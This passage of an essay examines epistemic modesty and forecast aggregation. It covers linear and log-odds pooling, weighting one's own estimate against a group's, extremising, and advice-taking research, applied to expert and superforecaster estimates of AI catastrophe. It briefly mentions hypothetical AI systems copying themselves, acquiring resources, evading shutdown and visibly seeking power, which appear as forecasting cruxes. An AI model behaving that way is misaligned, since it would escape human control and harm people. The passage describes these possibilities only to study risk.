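Elga pressed a harder objection, that a method of forming beliefs gives contradictory instructions if it ever recommends abandoning itself for a rival. The conciliatory view might require a philosopher to assign a disputed theory a probability of exactly 52%, but also to lose faith in the conciliatory view because others reject it, and so to assign the theory more than 52%. Elga's remedy was to apply the view to every disagreement except those about the view itself. Lewis reluctantly adopts much the same exception. Christensen finds it unconvincing, since people form their opinions about disagreement by the same fallible kind of thinking as their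 other philosophical opinions, and have no better reason to trust it there.

Christensen questions how much Elga's objection proves. Hardly anyone would reject the principle that someone who has thought about a complex question for ten minutes should become less confident on learning that many cleverer people, after long and independent study, all came to the opposite conclusion. But this principle can also be applied to itself, so Elga's objection would refute it too. Christensen concludes that rational belief involves several ideals, which occasionally conflict. One is to respect evidence of one's own mistakes, and another is to keep one's beliefs in line with one's opinion of what the evidence supports. Someone with reason to doubt the correct theory of rationality can't satisfy both perfectly. But a doctor who has reached a firm diagnosis, and then realises that she has hardly slept and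 that several rested colleagues disagree, should still become less sure of it.

Christensen (2026) takes the defence further in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*). He imagines a student, Modini, who is 95% confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. She learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and over 20% favour the opposite answer, so she drops to 75%. Then some senior students persuade her that rational people ignore other people's opinions and rely on their own minds. She defers to them about what is rational, as a modest person would, but keeps her 75%. She now holds a belief that she considers irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many of them think it can never be reasonable.

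An earlier defence of people like Modini was that they can expect 75% to be more *accurate* than 95%, even if it is less rational. Christensen now thinks this won't work in general, because it depends on how one measures accuracy, and a modest person may defer to others about that as well. If inaccuracy is the distance between a probability and the truth, someone who is 75% confident should expect an error of 0.375 from their own figure and only 0.275 from 95%. But Christensen argues that no such defence is necessary. Suppose someone does a sum, feels certain of the answer, and then learns that they are short of oxygen and that people in that state get such sums right about one time in six. Their confidence should drop to about one in six. They can see this just by knowing that people in their condition are often confident and wrong, without a theory of rationality or a measure of accuracy.

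If that is correct, a person who is quite unsure whether the modesty argument is good philosophy can still have a reason to move their 30% estimate. Able people who estimate the risk of catastrophe reach very different numbers, so most of them must be far off, and the person has no special evidence of being an exception. This doesn't determine how far to move, and Christensen doesn't claim that it does.

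### Why modesty does not favour a low number

The modesty argument can raise an estimate as easily as lower it, although in public argument people mostly appeal to modesty to calm someone down. The superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 is a reason for someone at 30% to lower their estimate and for someone at 2% to raise it. A very low estimate isn't modest in itself, because someone who says 0.1% is claiming odds of 999 to 1 that there will be no catastrophe, which takes as much confidence as saying 99.9%.

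Lewis imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all held the correct probability of catastrophe until, overnight, each lost some knowledge and acquired some biases. They wake up with different opinions and no memory of the original one. If those who lost least tend to give higher figures than the rest, the best guess at the original is higher still, beyond the group's average, and the reverse holds if they tend to give lower figures. If their figures vary widely, everyone should be very unsure, including those who feel sure that no catastrophe will happen.

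People are also tempted to infer from great uncertainty that the risk is small. Many readers thought the economist Tyler Cowen was arguing this way in a 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In the version republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he observes that most living Americans have spent their whole lives without radical technological change, in a bubble "outside of history". He thought AI was ending that period, with results that nobody could foresee. In the discussion beneath *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, one reader was baffled that uncertainty should count against a risk, when people normally take it to do the opposite. The reply was that Cowen meant it to count against any *particular* outcome, including the end of humanity.

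Scott Alexander's answer, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), gave the inference its name. He parodied it as saying that the situation is completely uncertain and we have no idea how it could go, "Therefore, it'll be fine." He pointed out that people had reasoned the same way about advanced AI. Because nobody could say when it would come, they treated it as distant, even though something with an unknown date may happen soon. AI then moved faster than most of them had expected.

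Detailed stories about the future are nearly always wrong. This point is close to the one Alexander attacks, but it is sound. If a story of catastrophe needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has less than a 3% chance of coming true. But catastrophe could happen in other ways, and twenty mutually exclusive routes to it, each with a 1% chance, add up to 20%. Stories in which everything goes well are just as detailed, and each is just as unlikely. Treating all possibilities as equally likely can't turn ignorance into an estimate either, because the result depends on how the future is divided. Dividing it into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives 50%, while listing ten kinds of future, one of them catastrophic, gives 10% without any more knowledge.

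Doubt about one's own reasoning pulls an estimate towards what it would have been without that reasoning. A commenter on the *Response* pointed out that if people were radically unsure how safe AI is, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. Suppose two people would both say 10% if they set their own arguments aside, but one has argued their way down to 1% and the other up to 90%. If each comes to think there is only an even chance that their argument is any good, the first should move from 1% to 5.5% and the second from 90% to 50%. *Epistemic modesty* raises the concern that such self-doubt has no natural stopping place, since one can doubt each corrected estimate in turn until one believes almost nothing. In this example, repeated doubt would bring both people to 10%, not to zero.

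A person who says "we cannot know, so the risk is small" needs a low figure to fall back on. They may be reasoning, without saying so, that disasters killing a tenth of humanity within five years are very rare, perhaps unknown, and that they have seen no convincing reason to think this century is different. That is a respectable argument, but its strength depends on how well the record of the past applies.

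## How far to move towards others

Someone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 30% and learns that a well-informed group puts it at 1% has a reason to lower their estimate, but that reason alone doesn't determine whether to lower it to 25% or to 1.1%. Choosing a new estimate takes five steps.

1. Choose the group, preferably before looking at its number. Its members should have answered the same question, with the same date and assumptions.
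2. Judge how large the group's typical error is compared with one's own, going by things like past results and time spent on the subject.
3. Judge how far the members share their errors with each other and with oneself.
4. Choose a formula for combining the numbers.
5. Compute, then try other inputs that one could have defended, and report the range.

The search for a group can fail when hardly anyone has studied the question. Lewis, who was working on biological catastrophes when he wrote his essay, thought this was true of his own field. He suggests consulting experts in neighbouring fields, or asking whether many equally reasonable people would agree if they looked at the same problem.

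### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

Statisticians use the word *pooling* for combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated formula. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves. Log-odds pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. For estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a weight $w$ on the first, the formulas are

$$P = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + (1-w)\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

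With equal weights, the two answers move further apart as the lower estimate falls:

| Group's estimate (own estimate 30%) | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 15.05% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 15.005% | 0.65% |

Under linear pooling, someone who starts at 30% ends up with almost the same estimate whether the group says 1% or 0.01%, although the second figure is a hundred times smaller.

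The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear formula. If exactly one of several experts has the right answer, and nobody can tell which, then averaging their probabilities is correct. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that their own picture of how AI will develop is right, and a 50% chance that the other picture is, should therefore estimate 15.5%.

The post also shows that probabilities pooled by averaging log-odds can fail to sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Log-odds pooling gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Rescaling the figures to total 100% makes the probability of the first outcome depend on whether anyone asked about the other two. Someone who divides catastrophes by cause and pools the estimates for each cause separately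 will have the same problem.

A single absurdly small estimate can also distort log-odds pooling. If nine people say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, the linear average is 9% and the log-odds average is 1.7%. But with rare events, linear pooling is vulnerable to estimates that are far too high. A commenter on the post imagined ten people estimating the chance that random numbers win a lottery, nine of whom say 1 in 100 million and one of whom says 1 in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Averaging the log-odds gives 1 in 20 million. In a large group the median avoids both problems, because one extreme answer barely changes it.

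The best theoretical argument for pooling log-odds is that the result is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the person at 30% and the group at 1% both learn something with a Bayes factor of 0.5. Pooling their log-odds gives 3.2% in either order. Pooling their probabilities gives 8.4% if they pool first and 9.1% if they update first.

Log-odds pooling also has some practical support. Another commenter on the post simulated experts who watch the same events but stop watching at different times. The expert who watches longest has the best estimate, which tends to be the most extreme. Log-odds pooling gives extreme estimates more influence, and it did better over a wide range of settings. The same commenter says that on resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and averages of log-odds consistently beat averages of probabilities.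 Those questions resolve within a few years at most, so they can't show which formula is better for a catastrophe to which most people assign a probability of a few per cent or less.

Log-odds pooling seems the better default for weighing a group's considered opinion against one's own on a single question. Linear pooling is better when the estimates come from rival views of the world, only one of which can be right. Many disputes about AI are partly of that kind, and in those cases it's honest to report both results, 6% and 15%. According to the post, decisions also depend on probabilities, not log-odds. If the value of a precaution is proportional to the risk, a 50% chance that 30% is right contributes 15 percentage points to the risk that justifies it, however low the other estimate is.

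Either average is usually safer than relying on one expert. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved a version of this for averages of forecasts: the average does substantially better than an expert chosen at random if each additional expert adds less than the one before, in a sense they define precisely. Without some assumption about how the experts' information is related, no rule can guarantee anything useful.

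### The weight on one's own estimate

So far the weights have been equal, which is right when the people making the estimates are equally reliable. When some are more reliable than others, a formula gives the weight that minimizes the expected error.

Let $T$ be the log-odds that a careful judge with all the available evidence would give. The person's own log-odds are $T + e_1$ and the group's are $T + e_2$, where the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero over many questions. Their typical sizes (standard deviations) are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the person puts weight $w$ on their own log-odds, the expected squared error of the result is

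$$V(w) = w^2 s_1^2 + (1-w)^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r s_1 s_2 .$$

This is a U-shaped curve in $w$. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

$$2w s_1^2 - 2(1-w)s_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r s_1 s_2 = 0,$$

and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

An error of 2 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4, and an error of 1 by about 2.7. If the careful judge would say 5%, someone with a typical error of 2 could easily say anything from 0.7% to 28%, while a group with a typical error of 1 would mostly give answers between 2% and 12%.

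If those are the person's error and the group's, then $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$. If the errors are unrelated, the weight on the person's own estimate is 1/5, or 0.2, and their 30% becomes 2.1%. If the correlation is 0.5, the weight is zero and they should adopt the group's 1%. Their own estimate adds nothing in that case because, with these numbers, their error amounts to the group's error plus some unrelated noise.

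| Own typical error, relative to the group's | Errors unrelated | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 → 6.2% | 0.50 → 6.2% | 0.50 → 6.2% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.31 → 3.1% | 0.25 → 2.5% | 0.14 → 1.7% |
| Twice as large | 0.20 → 2.1% | 0.13 → 1.6% | 0 → 1.0% |

Each cell shows the weight on the person's own estimate and their revised estimate if they start at 30% and the group's estimate is 1%. In the bottom row, the weight is negative when the correlation is above 0.5, so in theory the person should move past the group's estimate to below 1%. Nobody knows these correlations well enough to act on that, so it's sensible to treat a negative weight as zero. A person who is a better judge than the group should move less. Someone whose typical error is half the group's, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the group's, keeps a weight of 0.8 and moves only to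 16.8%.

These inputs are guesses, but the size of the disagreement provides a check on them. On the log-odds scale, 30% and 1% are 3.75 apart. If the person and the group both had typical errors of 1, and those errors were uncorrelated and followed a bell curve, a gap that large would occur less than once in a hundred questions. With typical errors of 2 and 1, it would occur about once in eleven. So a person who disagrees this much with a group they respect should suspect that at least one side is much less reliable than they had supposed, or that the two are answering different questions.

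### When the group shares its mistakes

The group's typical error depends on how independent its members are. Suppose each of $n$ members has a typical error $s$, and the correlation between any two members' errors is $\rho$. The squared error of their average is then

$$s_2^2 = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the person is as accurate as the other members and has errors correlated with theirs in the same way, the weight formula reduces to $w = 1/(n+1)$. This is Lewis's rule for peers, and it holds however strongly the errors are correlated.

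Lewis's rule stops holding when the members of a group share errors that the person doesn't. Take a hundred people, each as accurate as the person, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the person's. Their average is about as accurate as that of two independent people, so the person should keep a weight of 0.34 on their own estimate, rather than the 1/101 that the rule gives. This is the best argument for holding out against a large and close-knit community, whether its members are alarmed about AI or find the alarm silly. But it applies only to someone whose view comes from outside the community. A person who learned the subject from the community's books and then changed one assumption probably shares most of its errors.

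For the same reason, adding a second group with different habits of thought can improve an estimate more than adding many members to the first. Averaging the estimates of two equally accurate groups reduces the typical error to 71% of one group's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 97% if the correlation is 0.9.

### Correcting for bias

The derivation assumes that errors average out to zero. If the person knows that a group tends to err in one direction, they should correct its estimate before pooling. For example, if they have good evidence that the group's odds are typically half what they should be, they double the odds, which turns 1% into 2%. Applying the weight of 0.2 then gives 3.6% instead of 2.1%.

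People usually suspect that a group is biased but can't be sure in which direction. Forecasters known for their success on short-range questions may expect too little change, or they may have learned to resist exciting stories that mislead everybody else. An uncertain bias should be included in the group's typical error, $s_2$. If the bias could be 1 in log-odds either way, $s_2^2$ rises from 1 to 2, the weight on the person's own estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and their adjusted estimate becomes 3.4%. They also have to raise $s_1$ to account for their own possible biases, because adjusting only for the group's can give the group's estimate far too little weight.

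### When the answer lies outside the range of opinions

Any average of two estimates lies between them. An estimate in that range is right when people have read the same evidence differently, but it can be badly wrong when they have looked at different evidence, as when Adam saw only the leaves and Beatrice only the bark.

Two people both start at 5%. One studies the safety record of laboratories and the other studies trends in the cost of making viruses. Each ends up at 20%, and neither knows what the other found. An average of their estimates, by either formula, is 20%. But going from 5% to 20% raises the odds from 1/19 to 1/4, a Bayes factor of 4.75. If the two pieces of evidence are independent (given that a catastrophe will happen, and also given that it won't), both factors apply:

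$$\frac{1}{19}\times 4.75\times 4.75 = 1.19,$$

which is a probability of 54%. If both had read the same report, the factor would apply once and the answer would be 20%. If half of the strength of each person's evidence (on the log scale) came from a common source, it would be 35%.

How far to move towards other people's estimates depends on where those people started, so the estimates alone aren't enough to go on. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two examples in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. Their combined evidence supports 50% if they both started from 10%, but only 10% if they both started from 50%.

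Before averaging, the person should ask whether the others know facts they don't. If so, the person should learn those facts and update on them. If the others know the same facts but have reached a different estimate, averaging is appropriate. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe seem mostly to fall into the second case, since anyone can read the arguments behind them, but a biologist with access to unpublished results may well be an exception.

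### Extremising

Averages lose independent evidence, so forecasting researchers often push the pooled figure further out, towards 0 or 1. They call this *extremising*. The usual method is to multiply the pooled log-odds by a number $a$ greater than 1, which in terms of probabilities is

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why it helps to move an averaged forecast further from 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best available estimate is 99%, a person's error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by many, so the average of several people's answers will be too low. Medians don't have this problem, and averages of log-odds arguably don't either. The other reason applies to every kind of average. Forecasters know they lack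 some of the relevant information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than their own evidence would suggest. If each lacks different information, the group has more of it than any one member, so its pooled forecast should be less cautious than each member's.

Baron and colleagues tested the idea on the first year of a large forecasting study, in which about 2,000 people gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. For forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value of $a$ was 2.43 for the average and 1.78 for the median. For the less expert it was 3.08 and 2.34, as one would expect if they held back more and made noisier guesses. Extremising the experts' average improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the values of $a$ came from the same questions used to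 measure the improvement. In later work the same team found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were already much too extreme.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a version of extremising that works on log-odds and has a single adjustable number, using data from over 1,300 experts on geopolitical questions. The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges that extremising did well on those questions, but expresses concern about the freedom to choose the number.

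*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that the right adjustment depends on how much people's information overlaps. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two people each see it come up heads once. Each correctly says that the chance it has two heads is 2/3. The right combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips. Their answers are the same in both cases, so combining them correctly requires knowing whether they saw the same flip. In the paper's more general model, forecasts based on identical information need no extremising (moving the average closer to 0 or 1), and the amount that helps grows as the overlap shrinks. The paper therefore recommends plain averaging for forecasters who work closely together and extremising for those who have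 studied separate sources.

This removes most of the case for extremising estimates of catastrophe. The superforecasters who put extinction at 1% had shared their arguments in teams, so that figure already reflects much of their combined knowledge. Applying the experts' value of 1.78 would turn that 1% into 0.03%, even though that value was fitted to elections and resignations.

Extremising can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. The usual formula pushes a probability away from 50%, which makes sense only if forecasters start from about 50%. The two people who went from 5% to 20% on independent evidence should end up at 54%, but extremising their 20% with $a = 2$ takes it down to 5.9%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), whose method is for forecasts of quantities, move the average forecast away from the prior mean instead. Neyman and Roughgarden also move it away from the prior, and prove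 that someone who knows the prior can give a substantially better guarantee this way than anyone could without it. If a group started at 0.1% for a rare catastrophe and its evidence took it to 1%, extremising should take it above 1%, but the usual formula would take it below.

### How people actually use advice

Left to themselves, most people move too little. In the standard experiment a participant answers a question, such as how many calories there are in an orange, then sees someone else's answer and may revise their own. Psychologists measure the *weight of advice*:

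$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{second answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}.$$

Someone who estimates 40, hears an adviser's estimate of 80, and moves to 52 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the adviser is randomly chosen and equally good, a weight of 0.5 is the most accurate on average. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, compare that benchmark with the weight usually reported in the literature, about 0.3.

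Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this tendency and called it "egocentric discounting". According to *Context of advice*, a later review, theirs is one of the experiments for which the ideal weight can be calculated, and participants gave the advice less weight than that. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. They responded to quality, but not enough. *Context of advice* points out that even an equal split discounts the advice when the adviser is an expert. If an adviser's typical error is half one's own and unrelated to it, the best weight for the advice is 0.8.

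People do even worse with several advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If the advisers are as good as the participant, that total should be 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 respectively. If a participant gives eight independent and equally good advisers a total weight of 40%, their typical error falls to 62% of its original size, compared with 33% under equal weights. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) still found that taking advice improved accuracy substantially, though by less than was possible.

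These averages hide a good deal of variation. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their answer with the advice in only some cases, so a mean weight of 0.3 could come from three people in ten adopting the advice outright while the other seven ignore it. A common explanation for discounting advice is that people know their own reasons but can't see anyone else's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* agrees that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that discounting it may serve them well outside the laboratory, where people who are too trusting can come to serious harm. That argument is fair when the adviser may gain from misleading the person, as a salesman might, but it has less force when the advice is the median estimate of a group whose members don't know the person exists.

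Nobody has run this experiment on estimates of catastrophe, where there is no known answer to check against. If people behave as they do with calories, a person at 30% who hears that the group says 1% will give the group a weight of about 0.3. That moves them to 12% if they average log-odds, or 21% if they average probabilities. If the person's typical error is 2 in log-odds, the group's is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the person's expected error after averaging log-odds is 1.43, compared with 0.89 at the best weight and 1 if they copied the group. Someone who has moved about a third of the way therefore has reason to check whether they weighed the two estimates or just did what felt comfortable.

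### What deference does to the group

Following this advice makes a person's estimate more accurate, but it can make the group's estimate less accurate if people then report their adjusted estimates as though they were their initial ones. For example, when the three people at 30%, 10% and 5% spoke in turn, the first speaker's opinion got two-thirds of the weight.

This effect persists as more people join in. Suppose ten people speak in turn, each reporting the average of their own initial estimate and all the reports so far. The first initially thinks 30% and the other nine think 5%, so the average of their initial estimates is 7.5%. The first reports 30%. The second averages 30% and 5% and reports 17.5%. The third averages 30%, 17.5% and 5% and also reports 17.5%, as does everyone after that. An outsider sees nine people agreeing on a number that none of them initially believed, and the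 average of the ten reports is 18.75%. If the person at 30% had spoken last, the average of the reports would have been 5.25%.

With $n$ speakers following this rule, the $k$-th speaker's initial estimate gets a weight of

$$\frac{n+1}{n\,k\,(k+1)}$$

in the average of the reports. The first speaker always has more than half of the total, however many people follow, and in a group of ten the last has 1%. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, averaging ten initial estimates leaves 32% of one person's typical error, but averaging ten such reports leaves 59%. For a hundred people the figures are 10% and 54%.

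The later speakers could avoid this if they knew how the earlier ones had arrived at their numbers. The third speaker could work out that someone who moved to 17.5% after hearing 30% must have started at 5%, and would then report 13.3%. But people rarely know who has listened to whom.

Stubbornness makes individuals less accurate but protects the accuracy of the group. If each of the ten speakers gives the average of the earlier reports a weight of only 0.3, roughly what people do in experiments, the average of their reports has 34% of one person's typical error, almost as low as if nobody deferred. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* makes a related point about juries. Ninety-nine jurors see the same evidence and vote without talking to each other. If each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Every juror then has good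 reason to trust the majority more than themselves, but the majority deserves that trust only while jurors keep voting on their own judgment. Lewis has the same worry about whole communities, which would never discover anything new if everybody deferred.

Anyone relying on a published group figure should therefore find out whether the members gave their estimates before or after hearing each other's. If they gave them afterwards, a hundred estimates may carry no more information than three or four independent ones. The person using the figure should then use a larger $s_2$ in the weight formula and so keep more of their own initial estimate.

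## What forecasters and experts say, and how reliable they have been

Applying the weight formula requires a group that has answered the right question and some idea of how wrong that group tends to be. For global catastrophe, most of the evidence on both comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has asked experts and superforecasters such questions since 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

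The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar swaps these two numbers, although her tables count 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered as AI specialists.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone argued and forecast again.

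Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers paid participants for predicting each other's answers on the long-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recommended this method, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons, which gave participants a motive to persuade each other.

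These were the medians for 2100. In the rows for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that cause.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
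| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, where the gap on extinction is 2.6 for AI and about half a point for nuclear weapons. But the ratio between the two groups' odds of extinction is almost the same for both risks, so an explanation that applies only to AI can't fully explain the disagreement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile the world is in general.

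Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and several later gave practical reasons in the discussion under the institute's announcement. One had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more readily when they will never be embarrassed by the result. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But this evidence is only about the worried participants, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts just as little.

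Reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's answers, may not show whose forecasts to trust. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar says that these lower figures would deserve more weight if skill at predicting other people's answers goes with accuracy about the distant future, which nobody has been able to check. One reason to doubt this link is that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small circle of people who have spent years comparing forecasts.

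### Two months of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, this time through an adversarial collaboration with only 22 people. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The organisers picked eleven "sceptics" from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and argued well for their estimates. The eleven "concerned" participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

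The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, wrote on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned specialists in AI risk. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their mean had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Both figures overstate the effect of the argument, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of the language model GPT-4.

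The superforecasters probably understood the case for worrying about AI, because the participants could summarise each other's arguments well. Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected otherwise. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said he saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours when they had not after up to 100, though nobody has tested this.

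The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers thought of about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

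That would be a tenfold increase, but the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from the question. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is a sceptic's estimate after a negative finding, then

$$0.1\% = 0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99\,x,$$

so *x* is 0.091%. In the most likely case, they would hardly move. For a typical pair with one person from each side, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

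Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants would change their estimates depending on how research on controlling AI systems went and whether great powers fought a long war, which they thought could set off a race to build AI. The sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies, or to AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities would not have changed either group's estimates much. Both groups said they would change their estimates if their own peers did, so they were willing to defer to others, but mostly to people on their own side.

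The groups agreed more closely on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI able to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would exist by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The groups differed sharply on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

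The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups were extrapolating from the past. The sceptics' figure already reflects the assumption of slow change, so anyone who adopts it and then lowers it because the world usually changes slowly is counting the same consideration twice.

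#### Why 0.12% is not the superforecasters' estimate

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, but their 0.12% is probably lower than what superforecasters as a whole think, because the organisers chose them for having low estimates. If two-thirds of all superforecasters were below 1%, for example, the median of those two-thirds would be at the 33rd percentile of the whole group. The whole group's median in the tournament was 0.38% for extinction alone. A group chosen without regard to its opinions should have given a somewhat higher figure for the broader event, which includes collapse.

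The concerned group's 20% is also a poor measure of what experts think, since the AI experts in the tournament gave 3% for extinction. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200 in the collaboration and about 8 in the tournament. The collaboration was a good way to find out why people disagree, and its organisers wanted a wide gap for that purpose. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 30% and gives superforecasters equal weight in log-odds would end at 3.9% using the superforecasters' figure from the tournament, but at 2.2% if they wrongly used the sceptical group's figure from the collaboration.

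### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

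| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every line. Each ratio between the columns is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters', and multiplying the four gives 65. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four results were independent. But they are nearly one result, because they all followed from language models improving faster than people had expected. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is about 3, which is real but far from conclusive evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

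Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

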